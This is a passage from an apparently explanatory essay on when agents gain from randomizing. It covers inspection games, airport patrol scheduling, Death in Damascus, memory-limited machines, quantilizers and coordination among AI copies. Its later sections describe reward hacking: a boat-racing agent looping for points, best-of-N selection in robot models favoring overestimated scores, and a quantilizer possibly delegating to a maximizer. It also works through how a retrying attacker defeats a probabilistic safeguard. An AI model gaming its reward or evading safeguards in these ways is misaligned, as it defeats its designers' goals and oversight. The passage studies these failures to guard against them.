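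An indifferent player gains nothing by randomizing, so even a tiny fee can deter them from doing it. Halpern describes a version of rock-paper-scissors that he and Rafael Pass studied, in which a player who randomizes pays a small fee. Whatever one player does, the other has a single move that does at least as well on average as any mixture, and playing that move avoids the fee. Neither player would therefore randomize in an equilibrium. But no pair of fixed moves is an equilibrium either, so the game has no equilibrium, however small the fee. Halpern thinks such fees are realistic because randomizing takes mental effort.

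John Harsanyi, the game theorist who objected to Kadane and Larkey, offered one answer to the puzzle in 1973. He supposed that every player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons. In matching pennies at k = 8, suppose Row gets a bonus for playing Top and Column gets one for playing Left. Each bonus is equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and only the player who receives it knows its size. Row does best to play Top when Row's bonus is above 1 − 8q, and Column does best to play Left when Column's bonus is above 2p − 1. Together, these conditions give p ≈ 0.537 and q ≈ 0.126. If the bonuses never exceed 0.01 in size, p ≈ 0.504 and q ≈ 0.125. As the bonuses shrink, the players approach the equilibrium odds of 1/2 and 1/8.

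In this version, each player has a definite best action almost every time, so neither randomizes. Column plays Left about one time in eight, when Column's private bonus for it is highest. Game theorists call this result purification because it replaces a mixed strategy with a pure one (a fixed choice for each bonus a player might receive). It fits Aumann's view that a mixed strategy's probabilities describe what the other players don't know.

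Purification works only if the opponent can't learn the agent's private reasons. An opponent with a copy of an AI agent and its inputs could run the copy to predict the agent's choice, unless part of the decision depends on something the opponent can't reproduce. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) studies games in which a player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another player but can't predict that player's random draws. Such simulation raises the players' total welfare in some games and not in others, and determining whether it does so in a given game is computationally intractable in general.

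Another answer is that Row may be able to commit publicly to particular odds. The table above shows why this would help. If Column believes that Row will play Top 49 percent of the time, Left is slightly better for Column than Right, and Row earns 4.43. At 51 percent, Column switches to Right and Row's payoff falls to 1.49. Row now has a strong reason to keep to particular odds, because Column's choice depends on them.

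However, the commitment has to be binding. Once Row expects Column to play Left, Row would earn 8 by playing Top and only 1 by playing Bottom, so if Row can reconsider, it will be tempted to play Top every time. If Column expects this, it will ignore the announcement.

### An inspection game

Inspectors can often commit, because they deal with many firms over many years and their record is visible. Suppose a regulator decides each month whether to inspect a firm, and the firm decides whether to break a rule. An inspection costs the regulator 1. A violation costs the regulator 10 if nobody inspects, and 4 in total if an inspector catches it in time. The firm gains 2 from a violation that goes unnoticed and loses 6 if caught.

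| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | −1, 0 | −4, −6 |
| Regulator does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

If the two choose at the same time, the regulator has to inspect with a probability p that leaves the firm indifferent between violating and complying. A violation earns the firm 2(1 − p) − 6p = 2 − 8p on average, which is zero at p = 1/4. The firm has to violate with a probability v that leaves the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. The regulator loses 1 + 3v on average if it inspects and 10v if it doesn't, and these are equal at v = 1/7. On average, the regulator then loses about 1.43 a month and the firm breaks the rule one month in seven.

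In equilibrium, a higher fine doesn't change how often the firm breaks the rule. If the firm loses 14 when caught instead of 6, the regulator's probability of inspecting falls from 1/4 to 1/8, but the firm's probability of breaking the rule stays at 1/7 because it depends only on the regulator's costs. Likewise, in matching pennies, a larger prize for Row changed only Column's probabilities.

If the regulator instead announces an inspection probability of 0.26 and sticks to it, a violation earns the firm 2 − 8 × 0.26 = −0.08 on average, so the firm complies. The regulator's monthly cost drops from 1.43 to 0.26, which covers only the inspections. The firm earns zero on average with or without the announcement, so all the benefit goes to the regulator and the public. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat this kind of leadership as a natural part of the subject.

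The regulator should aim for an inspection probability somewhat above 1/4. If it aims for exactly 1/4 but the true rate is 0.24, and the firm learns this, a violation earns the firm 0.08 on average. The firm then violates every month, and the regulator loses an average of 0.24 × 4 + 0.76 × 10 = 8.56. Inspecting with probability 0.30 instead of 0.26 raises the regulator's average loss by only 0.04 and leaves more room for errors in the inspection rate or in the estimate of what the firm stands to gain. An AI agent that randomizes imprecisely needs a similar margin wherever the other side's behavior changes suddenly at a threshold.

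### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on a game of this kind in August 2007. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the software, called ARMOR, which drew up random schedules for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog patrols in the terminals. In its model, the police commit to the odds of each possible schedule, and attackers of several types watch the patrols before each picks the best target for itself. ARMOR finds the odds that leave the police best off and draws schedules from them. Officers can override the results.

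*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes how the police previously placed checkpoints. They set up one a day, left it in place all day and followed a fixed, repeating sequence, so anyone who watched long enough could tell which road would be open. The sequence also did not depend on which targets mattered most.

In the model, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a better expected outcome than six teams that patrolled terminals uniformly at random. Both schedules were random, so the gain came from weighting the odds by the importance of the targets. The inspector of the two sites did better with 75/25 odds than with a fair coin for the same reason. But the model also defined the attackers' goals and assumed that they choose perfectly, which favors a schedule designed for exactly those attackers.

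Taylor and colleagues therefore checked some of the assumptions. When they multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four, the best schedule stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed only slightly with two. They also paid volunteers to play a game of stealing gold guarded by pirates, showing them anywhere from none to all of the guards' strategy. ARMOR's odds did better than uniform ones in every condition, often by a large margin. Newer strategies did better still against some of these players by exploiting their mistakes.

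Evidence from the airport is much weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints turned up firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but not conclusive, and they give no figure for a comparable month under the old schedule. The police had also begun running several checkpoints a day because their budget had grown, so even a clear rise in arrests could have had another cause. Deterrence, a main purpose of the system, is almost impossible to measure because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen. Senior officers praised the system, and officers had not changed its schedules in practice. Two of the four evaluators had helped write the paper describing ARMOR.

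Publicity didn't undermine the system, because its patrol odds were calculated for an attacker who had already watched the patrols. Experts thought the system's visibility helped deter attacks.

### Opponents who predict

An opponent may be able to predict an agent's decision without ever having watched the agent. Philosophers study this with a problem called Death in Damascus. Death tells a traveler that the two of them have an appointment tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already written down the city, based on an extremely reliable prediction of where the traveler will be. If the traveler decides to stay in Damascus, they have reason to think Death will be there, so they wish to go to Aleppo. Deciding on Aleppo gives them the same reason to prefer Damascus.

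Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, treats this as a zero-sum game in which meeting Death is worth −100 and escaping is worth 0. He assumes that Death can predict which mixed strategy the traveler will choose but not how the coin will land. A fair coin then gives an expected −50 whatever Death does, whereas a traveler who favors either city should expect Death to be there. If seeing family in Damascus adds 5 to every outcome there, a fair coin is still best and gives an expected −47.5, which is another case where changing a player's own payoffs doesn't change that player's odds.

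Harper uses a test that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed. An act is ratifiable if, on the assumption that you have chosen it, no other act looks better. Neither city passes, but the coin does. In another of Harper's examples, which comes from Brian Skyrms, a predictor hides money under three shells according to which one it expects you to take:

- If it expects shell 1, it puts ten cents there.
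- If it expects shell 2, it puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3.
- If it expects shell 3, it puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2.

Shell 1 is the only fixed choice that passes Jeffrey's test, and it earns ten cents. Choosing shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3 also passes, and earns about $73 on average if the predictor guesses those shells in the same proportions, independently of the agent's random draw.

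Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a coin that Death can't predict. Most people feel the traveler should pay, since the coin raises the chance of survival from almost nothing to one half. Ahmed argued that under causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would bring about, the traveler should not pay. Lu's "On Dicing with Death" sets out the argument with survival worth 10 and death worth 0. Let x be the probability that Death is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is worth 10x, staying is worth 10(1 − x), and the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. One of the two cities is always worth at least 5, so the coin is never the best option. Under evidential decision theory, which judges acts by what they are evidence for, both cities are worth close to zero, so the coin is the best option.

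*Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts Ahmed's counterexample and uses it to argue for a replacement, functional decision theory. Lu replies that the story is incomplete without an explanation of how Death can predict a person so well but not a coin, and that supplying one weakens the case for paying.

A blog post that shares Ahmed's title, *Dicing with death*, examines what Death can foresee. A causal decision maker who leans toward Damascus will start to prefer Aleppo, and vice versa, so deliberation can end in perfect indecision. Something then has to break the tie, and to the traveler the tiebreaker works like a free coin flip. With a fee of d, the average payoffs are as follows.

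| What Death can foresee | Staying undecided | Paying for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Neither outcome | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only how the coin lands | 5 | −d |
| Only how the indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both outcomes | 0 | −d |

Ahmed's objection is persuasive only in the third row. The post argues that no choice is stable there, because a traveler who is certain to pay for the coin no longer expects Death to have predicted the destination, and so could save the fee by going straight to Aleppo. It still ranks paying for the coin as the best option.

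The table also supports Zollman's point that, in the original problem, the coin helps because Death can't foresee it, and the traveler's own uncertainty doesn't help. If Death could still read the traveler's mind after the toss, the traveler would see the result and want to toss again. An agent facing a good predictor therefore needs to randomize after the predictor's last chance to observe it, and then act on the result.

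### Predictors that react to randomizing

So far the predictor has treated a coin toss as an ordinary mixture of the two choices. Halpern shows that this assumption matters. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to choose. Tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable act, and it earns $500 on average. Halpern proves that a ratifiable act always exists if randomizing is free and if choosing a mixture gives the agent no more information about the world than the same mixture of the separate choices would.

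Now suppose that the predictor puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomize at all. An agent that plans to toss a coin should expect the money to be in the red box, so it would rather take that box outright. But if it plans to do that, it should expect the money to be in the blue box. No act is ratifiable anymore. Even so, an agent that can bind itself to choosing red with probability 0.99 and blue with probability 0.01 earns $990 on average, provided the predictor recognizes this as randomizing. Halpern doesn't think an agent must always choose a ratifiable act, and he accepts that the right choice may bring some regret.

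An agent has to consider how others will respond to randomizing itself, as well as to the action it selects. A predictor can remove the advantage of randomizing by punishing it. Suppose the predictor leaves both boxes empty whenever it expects a coin toss, and is right 90 percent of the time about agents that simply choose. Choosing either box outright earns $100 on average, while an agent whose coin toss the predictor foresees earns nothing. People can also reward randomizing. In Zollman's example, an acquaintance offers a guest two cookies, one larger than the other. The acquaintance will think the guest greedy for taking the larger and falsely modest for taking the smaller, but will approve if the guest tosses a coin.

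### Opponents who can try again

Randomizing can also help an attacker who can try repeatedly. Suppose a safeguard stops each attempt with probability 0.99, and the outcomes are independent. The probability that it fails at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 63 percent for 100 attempts. The attacker has a better than even chance of success after 69 attempts, and success is almost certain after 1,000. To keep the probability of any failure in 100 attempts below 1 percent, the safeguard would have to fail no more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

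The calculation assumes the draws are independent. A deterministic safeguard that stops an attempt once will stop the identical attempt every time, so the attacker must try something different. The outcome also depends on whether the attacker is penalized for failed attempts. A firm inspected with probability 1/4 has only about a 6 percent chance of getting away with ten violations in a row, and it loses 6 units every time an inspector catches it.

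## Randomizing because of the agent's own limits

An agent can have a reason to randomize even when nobody is watching it or trying to predict it. Its memory may be too small to hold all it has learned, the limit Icard examines, or its measure of value may contain errors.

### A coin tester with two states

Icard's main example is a machine that watches coin flips and has to guess the coin's bias. The coin lands heads either 99 percent of the time (hypothesis 1) or 90 percent of the time (hypothesis 2), and the two are equally likely at the start. A machine that could count tails would soon be almost certain. Icard's machine has only two states, one for each guess, so it can remember only its current guess.

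The deterministic version guesses hypothesis 1 until it first sees tails, then switches permanently to hypothesis 2. After n flips it is right with probability ½ × 0.99ⁿ + ½ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). This peaks at about 85 percent after 25 flips and then falls, because even the 99 percent coin eventually lands tails. It is right 68 percent of the time after 100 flips, 57 percent after 200, and barely more than half the time after 500.

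The randomized version can return to hypothesis 1 after leaving it. While it is guessing hypothesis 2, each heads sends it back with probability of about 0.034. If the coin is the 99 percent one, the machine abandons the correct guess on 1 percent of flips and returns to it on about 3.3 percent, so in the long run it is right 3.3/(3.3 + 1) = 77 percent of the time. If the coin is the 90 percent one, it moves to the correct guess on 10 percent of flips and abandons it on about 3 percent, so it is again right 77 percent of the time. It is less accurate than the deterministic version for roughly the first 60 flips and more accurate after that. Icard takes the design from Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover, who proved in the early 1970s that it is the best possible for two states.

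A mixture of deterministic two-state machines can't match this. It picks one machine by chance before the first flip and runs it throughout, so its accuracy is an average of its members' accuracies. The best deterministic two-state machine in the long run guesses according to the latest flip and is right 54.5 percent of the time, so no mixture can do better than that. The randomized machine makes a new draw each time heads comes up while it is in its second state. An engineer could make all those draws in advance and build them into a deterministic machine, but that machine would need far more than two states to store the list and keep its place in it.

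With unlimited memory, a mixture of deterministic machines can copy any randomized machine that faces finitely many possible inputs, so the Bayesian proof applies again. Randomness is therefore a limited substitute for memory. Icard reports that most complexity theorists think it doesn't make any new class of problems practical to solve, whether time or memory is scarce. His argument applies to an agent whose memory is already fixed.

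### Skipping stop signs

Icard also describes a driver who will pass 35 stop signs at empty intersections. At each one there is a 0.1 chance that an officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20, so skipping a sign costs 2 on average. Wear on the car grows with every stop, and K stops cost 1.1^K in total. If there were only one sign, the driver should stop, because stopping would cost 1.1 and skipping would cost 2 on average.

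With 35 signs, the best plan is to stop at 32 and skip any 3. The stops cost 1.1³² = 21.1 and the skips cost 6, but the driver has to remember how many signs they have skipped. A driver who remembers nothing can skip each sign with probability 0.1. The expected cost of stopping is (0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1)³⁵ = 1.09³⁵ = 20.4, and the expected cost of tickets is 35 × 0.1 × 2 = 7.

| Policy | Expected cost |
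|---|---|
| Stop at 32 signs and skip 3 (needs memory) | 27.1 |
| Skip each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Draw once: always stop with probability 0.9, otherwise always skip | 32.4 |
| Always skip | 71.0 |

A driver who randomizes at each sign saves about 70 percent as much as one with memory would. Randomizing only once, at the start of the trip, is worse than always stopping, because the driver then stops either at every sign or at none.

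Pigeons seem to make a similar trade. Icard describes experiments by Armando Machado in which pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got more food the more evenly they produced every pattern of a given length. For patterns of one peck, the birds learned to alternate, and for patterns of two, they learned to repeat left, left, right, right. For patterns of three, the shortest cycle that works is eight pecks long. None of the birds learned it, and almost all ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin tosses.

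### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar, planning his trip home. The highway has two exits that look alike. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The driver knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

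A deterministic policy has to do the same thing at both exits, so it earns 0 if he exits and 1 if he continues, and it never gets him home. Suppose he instead continues with probability c at each exit, using a new draw each time. He gets home with probability c(1 − c) and reaches the motel with probability c², so his expected payoff is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The slope, 4 − 6c, is zero at c = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit earns 1.25. Tossing a coin once in the bar earns at most 1, because the result only selects between a policy worth 0 and a policy worth 1.

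Piccione and Rubinstein also show that forgetting can make randomizing strictly better only if the agent can face the same decision more than once on a single path without being able to tell the occasions apart. They call this absentmindedness and credit the result to a 1957 paper by John Isbell. The result narrows Icard's thesis, because an agent that has forgotten a useful fact but never confuses an earlier decision with a later one always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any stochastic one. Icard's examples do meet the condition, since the coin tester can't tell the tenth flip from the three-hundredth.

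The driver may want to change his plan once he is on the road. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he sees an exit he should think it is the first with probability 0.6. If he now chooses a new c from here on, the best value appears to be 1/3, which raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who used c = 1/3 from the start would average only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that planning and acting involve different considerations and that there is no inconsistency.

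The conflict goes away if the driver takes his behavior at the other exit as fixed at c = 2/3 and decides only about the exit in front of him. Exiting earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where the 2 is the average payoff of arriving at the second exit and following the plan there. Because the payoffs are equal, he has no reason to abandon the plan but also no positive reason to follow it, so a developer would be wise to fix an agent's odds in advance rather than let it recalculate them at every exit.

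A forum post, *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal*, gives an even simpler case. An agent is in one of two states that it can't tell apart. In one state, action B earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while action A loses R and leaves it where it is. In the other state, the actions are reversed. The agent doesn't learn its rewards until later. If it always takes the same action, it loses R on every turn except perhaps the first. If it tosses a fair coin each turn to choose its action, it breaks even on average. If it has one bit of memory to record its last action, it can alternate between A and B and earn R on every turn except perhaps the first.

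### Conversations that share no memory

A language model that starts each conversation with no record of the others is in a similar position. Piccione and Rubinstein mention that Isbell read the decision maker in such problems as an organization whose members share the same interests but act at different times on the same simple instructions. This describes one model's many conversations well.

Suppose a company uses a model to handle refund requests and has enough staff to check one in ten. If the requests all look alike to the model, a deterministic policy sends either all of them or none of them to the staff. A policy that refers each request with probability 0.1 sends about 100 out of every 1,000, give or take 10 or so. Randomizing also helps an agent that fails at a programming task and starts again with no notes on what it tried, because it will eventually try something else instead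 of repeating the same fix, as it would under a deterministic policy.

Memory would work better than randomizing in both cases. A counter outside the model would refer exactly 100 requests in 1,000, and an agent that kept notes would never repeat a failed fix. The model may also need neither memory nor randomization, because real conversations differ. For example, it could refer every request that arrives in the first six minutes of the hour. Icard observes that a clock's second hand is random enough for some tasks.

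In most conversations, the model has no reason to randomize on these grounds. If the total value is just the sum of each conversation's value, the best answer to a given question is the same each time, and forgetting earlier conversations does no harm. Memory matters when conversations jointly determine one result, as the driver's stops do, and as the choices of many copies do when they act at once and need to choose differently.

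### Quantilizers

An agent with a perfect memory can still have the wrong objective. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a program trained on a boat racing game that got a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action is especially prone to it.

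Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a remedy called a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the agent starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and draws one in proportion to its base probability. At q = 1 it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the person might have taken.

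Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be the harm it does that the agent's utility function leaves out, which is never negative. The quantilizer keeps actions with a total base probability of q and scales their probabilities up to add to one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

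E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

A quantilizer that uses the top 10 percent therefore has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that uses the top 1 percent has at most 100 times as much. MIRI's example of an unreliable objective is making money on the stock market without regard to whether this causes a crash. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the plans human traders might choose would cause a crash, and that those plans are also the most profitable. A maximizer would certainly cause a crash, while a quantilizer would cause one with probability 1/1,000 at q = 0.1 and 1/100 at q = 0.01, even if its designers didn't know which plans were dangerous.

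### Why the draw matters

Always taking one particular plan from the top 10 percent might look as cautious as choosing among them at random, but it gives a much weaker bound on harm. If there are 10,000 equally likely plans, choosing one for certain makes it 10,000 times as likely as before, and the bound rises from 10 times the base level to 10,000 times. A forum post, *When to use quantilization*, notes that the same problem affects agents that maximize a weighted sum of their score and their resemblance to human behavior, since they also tend to settle on one action, which might account for all the harm.

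This argument concerns the worst case. Everitt and colleagues point out that randomizing would achieve nothing if errors were distributed randomly across states. It helps because, in examples like the boat race, the errors are in the states the agent seeks out.

They also calculate how much randomizing helps an agent that explores all the available states and then settles in one. Their version of the quantilizer picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most 0.1 percent of states have corrupt rewards, and at least 3.2 percent of states reach a threshold of 0.968. At least 96.8 percent of the qualifying states are then uncorrupted, so the agent's true reward averages at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. Under the same conditions, standard agents can end up with almost no true reward.

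Other kinds of randomness don't give the same protection. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with one action that leads to a good state and many that lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that mostly takes the best-looking action and sometimes acts at random spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The same happens to an agent that samples actions according to their scores, as a language model does with tokens, so raising a model's temperature doesn't turn it into a quantilizer. Their quantilizer chooses randomly between the two states rather than among the actions, so it ends up in the corrupt state only half the time.

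### How the bound weakens over repeated choices

The trader's 1 percent risk is for a single plan. If the quantilizer at q = 0.01 makes 100 separate plans, the chance that at least one causes a crash can reach 63 percent, compared with about 1 percent for a human trader who makes 100 plans. The expected number of crashes is still at most 100 times the human level, because the expected harm from separate plans adds up.

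The bound becomes far weaker when a disaster takes several steps. Suppose it requires five steps in a row, and a person would take each one with probability 1 in 100. A person then completes the sequence once in 10 billion attempts. If all five steps rank in the agent's top 1 percent, a quantilizer that draws again from that top 1 percent at each step completes the sequence every time. Each draw multiplies the probability by 100, so five draws multiply it by 10 billion. In general, n draws in a row weaken the bound from 1/q to 1/qⁿ.

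| Choices in a row | Maximum increase in harm if each choice uses the top 10% | Fraction to use at each choice to keep the increase within 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | top 1% |
| 2 | 100 times | top 10% |
| 5 | 100,000 times | top 40% |
| 10 | 10 billion times | top 63% |

By the tenth choice, limiting the increase to a factor of 100 leaves the agent little room to improve on imitation. The agent can instead rank complete plans and draw once from the top 1 percent. The five-step disaster then has a probability of at most one in 100 million, but the agent has to evaluate whole plans in advance and stick to the one it draws.

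### When quantilizing is the best choice

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which kinds of error favor a quantilizer. A quantilizer has the best guarantee if actions can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. If actions can be much better than their scores suggest but only slightly worse, either maximizing the score or imitating people gives a better guarantee. If errors can be huge in both directions, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

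Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a flawed score. In one, the program had to walk, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. In all three, programs trained to maximize the score gamed it, and the quantilizers outperformed them. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation at walking, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. One of those was a pinball game, the only environment where the theory's guarantees applied.

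Developers of language models often use a related method called best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, so best-of-N makes no answer more than N times as likely as before. This is the quantilizer's bound with N in place of 1/q, and it weakens as N grows. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that in models that control robots, increasing N makes the selection increasingly favor candidates with overestimated scores. The researchers then fixed N at 75 and spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates. Without any selection, the models completed tasks safely 43.8 percent of the time. The better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but spreading the choice too widely lost most of the gain.

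A Bayesian would rather correct the scores than randomize over them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this with best-of-N. It lowers an answer's estimated reward more the more unusual the answer is for the model, then picks the answer with the highest adjusted reward. If the penalty is large enough wherever the scores are wrong, the agent can safely take the best action instead of randomizing. The quantilizer works without this penalty but needs a base distribution that people can trust.

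It isn't clear where that distribution should come from. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) assumes that both the reward and the model that supplies the candidate answers are imperfect. If the model has bad habits, a quantilizer based on it can make them up to 1/q times as common. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that designers have no obvious way to choose q, and that lowering it can seem to improve results until the agent suddenly fails. How to train a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to a reply that Forethought, a research organization, gave to a reader of its newsletter.

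MIRI's summary and *Embedded Agency* differ on whether a quantilizer would hand its work to a maximizer. MIRI's summary says it would avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* argues that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a new agent. The 1/q bound applies to this decision too. If people would build a maximizer one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most one time in 10,000. That limit is per decision, though, and an agent that often writes or modifies software makes many such decisions.

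## Randomizing so that many copies do not all do the same thing

The absent-minded driver gets home only if he acts differently at two exits that look the same to him. Copies of an AI agent have the same difficulty when they all see the same thing at once but should do different things.

Suppose a company starts ten copies of an agent and shows each one the same list of ten tasks. Each copy has to pick one task without contacting the others, and the company gains 1 for each task that at least one copy does. Under a deterministic policy, all ten copies pick the same task and the company gains 1. If each copy instead picks a task at random, the chance that nobody picks a given task is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the copies cover about 6.5 tasks on average. If each copy has its own number from 1 to 10 and does the task at that position in the list, they cover all ten.

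The Bayesian proof that no mixture beats its best component doesn't apply here, because all ten copies choose using the same probabilities and the expected number of tasks covered isn't linear in those probabilities. The copies also have to draw independently, because copies that share one random number all pick the same task.

### When a label is better than a coin

The numbered policy is deterministic, but the copies can still act differently because each has a different number. A team falls back on randomizing when its copies have no such labels. Copies that different customers start at different times may not have them, and may not know how many other copies there are.

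The copies can also cover all ten tasks without being numbered if each uses a shared list to mark the task it has taken. But two copies that read the list at the same instant will see the same first free task, so the list needs a lock, or each copy needs to wait a random length of time before reading it.

With fixed assignments, tasks 6 to 10 never get done if only copies 1 to 5 start each day. If those five copies each pick a task at random instead, they cover 4.1 tasks a day on average rather than 5, but every task has a 41 percent chance of getting done each day.

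*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members share both a goal and a policy. In its main example, one group of people needs a ride home and another needs a ride to work. Two identical self-driving taxis each choose a destination. The team earns 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they go the same way. If each taxi goes home with probability p, they split up with probability 2p(1 − p), so the team earns 1 + 2p(1 − p) on average. This average peaks at 1.5, when p = 1/2. Telling one taxi to go home and the other to go to work earns 2.

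They prove that if no small change to the shared policy would improve the team's result, then no single member can improve it by changing its own policy, however large the change. Suppose one member could help by switching to some action. If every member moved a tiny probability ε onto that action, the chance that exactly one of them switched would be proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more did would be proportional to ε² or less. For small enough ε the change would therefore help, which contradicts the assumption. Once a developer has trained a shared policy to this point, improving the result further requires changing at least two copies.

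Changing several copies in different directions often helps. Emmons and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, whenever a shared policy of this kind randomizes, a nearby set of policies that differ from copy to copy does better. If one taxi becomes slightly more likely to go home, the other does best to go to work every time. In their randomly generated games, which had two to five players and two to five actions, the best shared policy they found randomized in 36 to 60 percent of games, depending on the game's size.

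Randomizing can also be the wrong response to a coordination problem. If each group of passengers is large enough to need both taxis, the team earns 1 when the taxis go the same way and nothing when they split up. The team then earns 0.5 on average if each taxi tosses a coin, and 1 if a rule always sends both taxis home.

In another example from Emmons and colleagues, ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. Without labels to tell them apart, the robots are most likely to get exactly one b if each chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, but even then they succeed only 39 percent of the time. They should therefore all choose a unless the other outcome is worth more than about 2.6.

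### Advice that defeats itself

Traffic is a harder case because the best choice depends on how many others make it. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used a game with two identical roads. If n of N drivers take a road, the trip takes each of them 20 + 80n/N minutes. If a navigation app told all 50 drivers that road B was quicker and they all believed it and took B, each would spend 100 minutes driving, while a lone driver on A would need about 22.

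The average trip takes 60 minutes if drivers split evenly between the roads, and 60.8 if 50 drivers each toss a fair coin. It takes 60 + 160(s − ½)² minutes, where s is the share of drivers on road A. When N drivers toss coins independently, (s − ½)² averages 1/(4N), so tossing coins instead of assigning roads adds 40/N minutes, which is 0.8 for 50 drivers and 0.04 for 1,000. Coins work much better here than they did for the ten tasks because the imbalance between the roads shrinks as a share of all drivers as their number grows, but with a thousand copies and a thousand tasks, about 37 percent of the tasks would still go undone.

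In the experiment, each driver was a separate call to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The call included the rules, the driver's own last five trips and a daily broadcast. The broadcast made a large difference.

| Daily broadcast to all 50 agents | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 |

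With no broadcast, nearly every agent changed roads each morning, so the crowd moved back and forth between the two roads. With the warning, about 96 percent of agents stayed on one road, leaving the other almost empty. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. The agents had evidently concluded that everyone else would switch. The pattern lasted for all 100 rounds.

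Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made almost no difference. Nearly all of the probability was on the same choice, so sampling noise didn't spread the agents over the roads. Letting the model reason first reduced the average trip under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, averaged about 92 minutes at its default reasoning setting with the tip alone. The warning also moved Claude and Gemini models toward the crowded road, though it added only about 3 and 5 minutes to their trips.

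Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in groups of 20. The groups averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning, which is what a group of that size would average by tossing coins. But the players probably weren't choosing that way, because some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it. How often they followed it varied from person to person about three times as much as it would have if everyone had chosen at the same odds. Lasting differences between people can spread out a crowd as well as chance does.

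Giving agents different information had a similar effect. When the researchers sent the warning to 5 of 20 agents and travel times to the rest, the average trip fell from 71 minutes to 65. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. Someone who lets a popular agent choose the road could have a longer trip than someone who chooses it themselves.

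Every prompt told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to outguess each other. The 60.8 minutes for coin tosses is also a calculated figure, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents would have achieved it if told to randomize.

### Agents that see each other's choices

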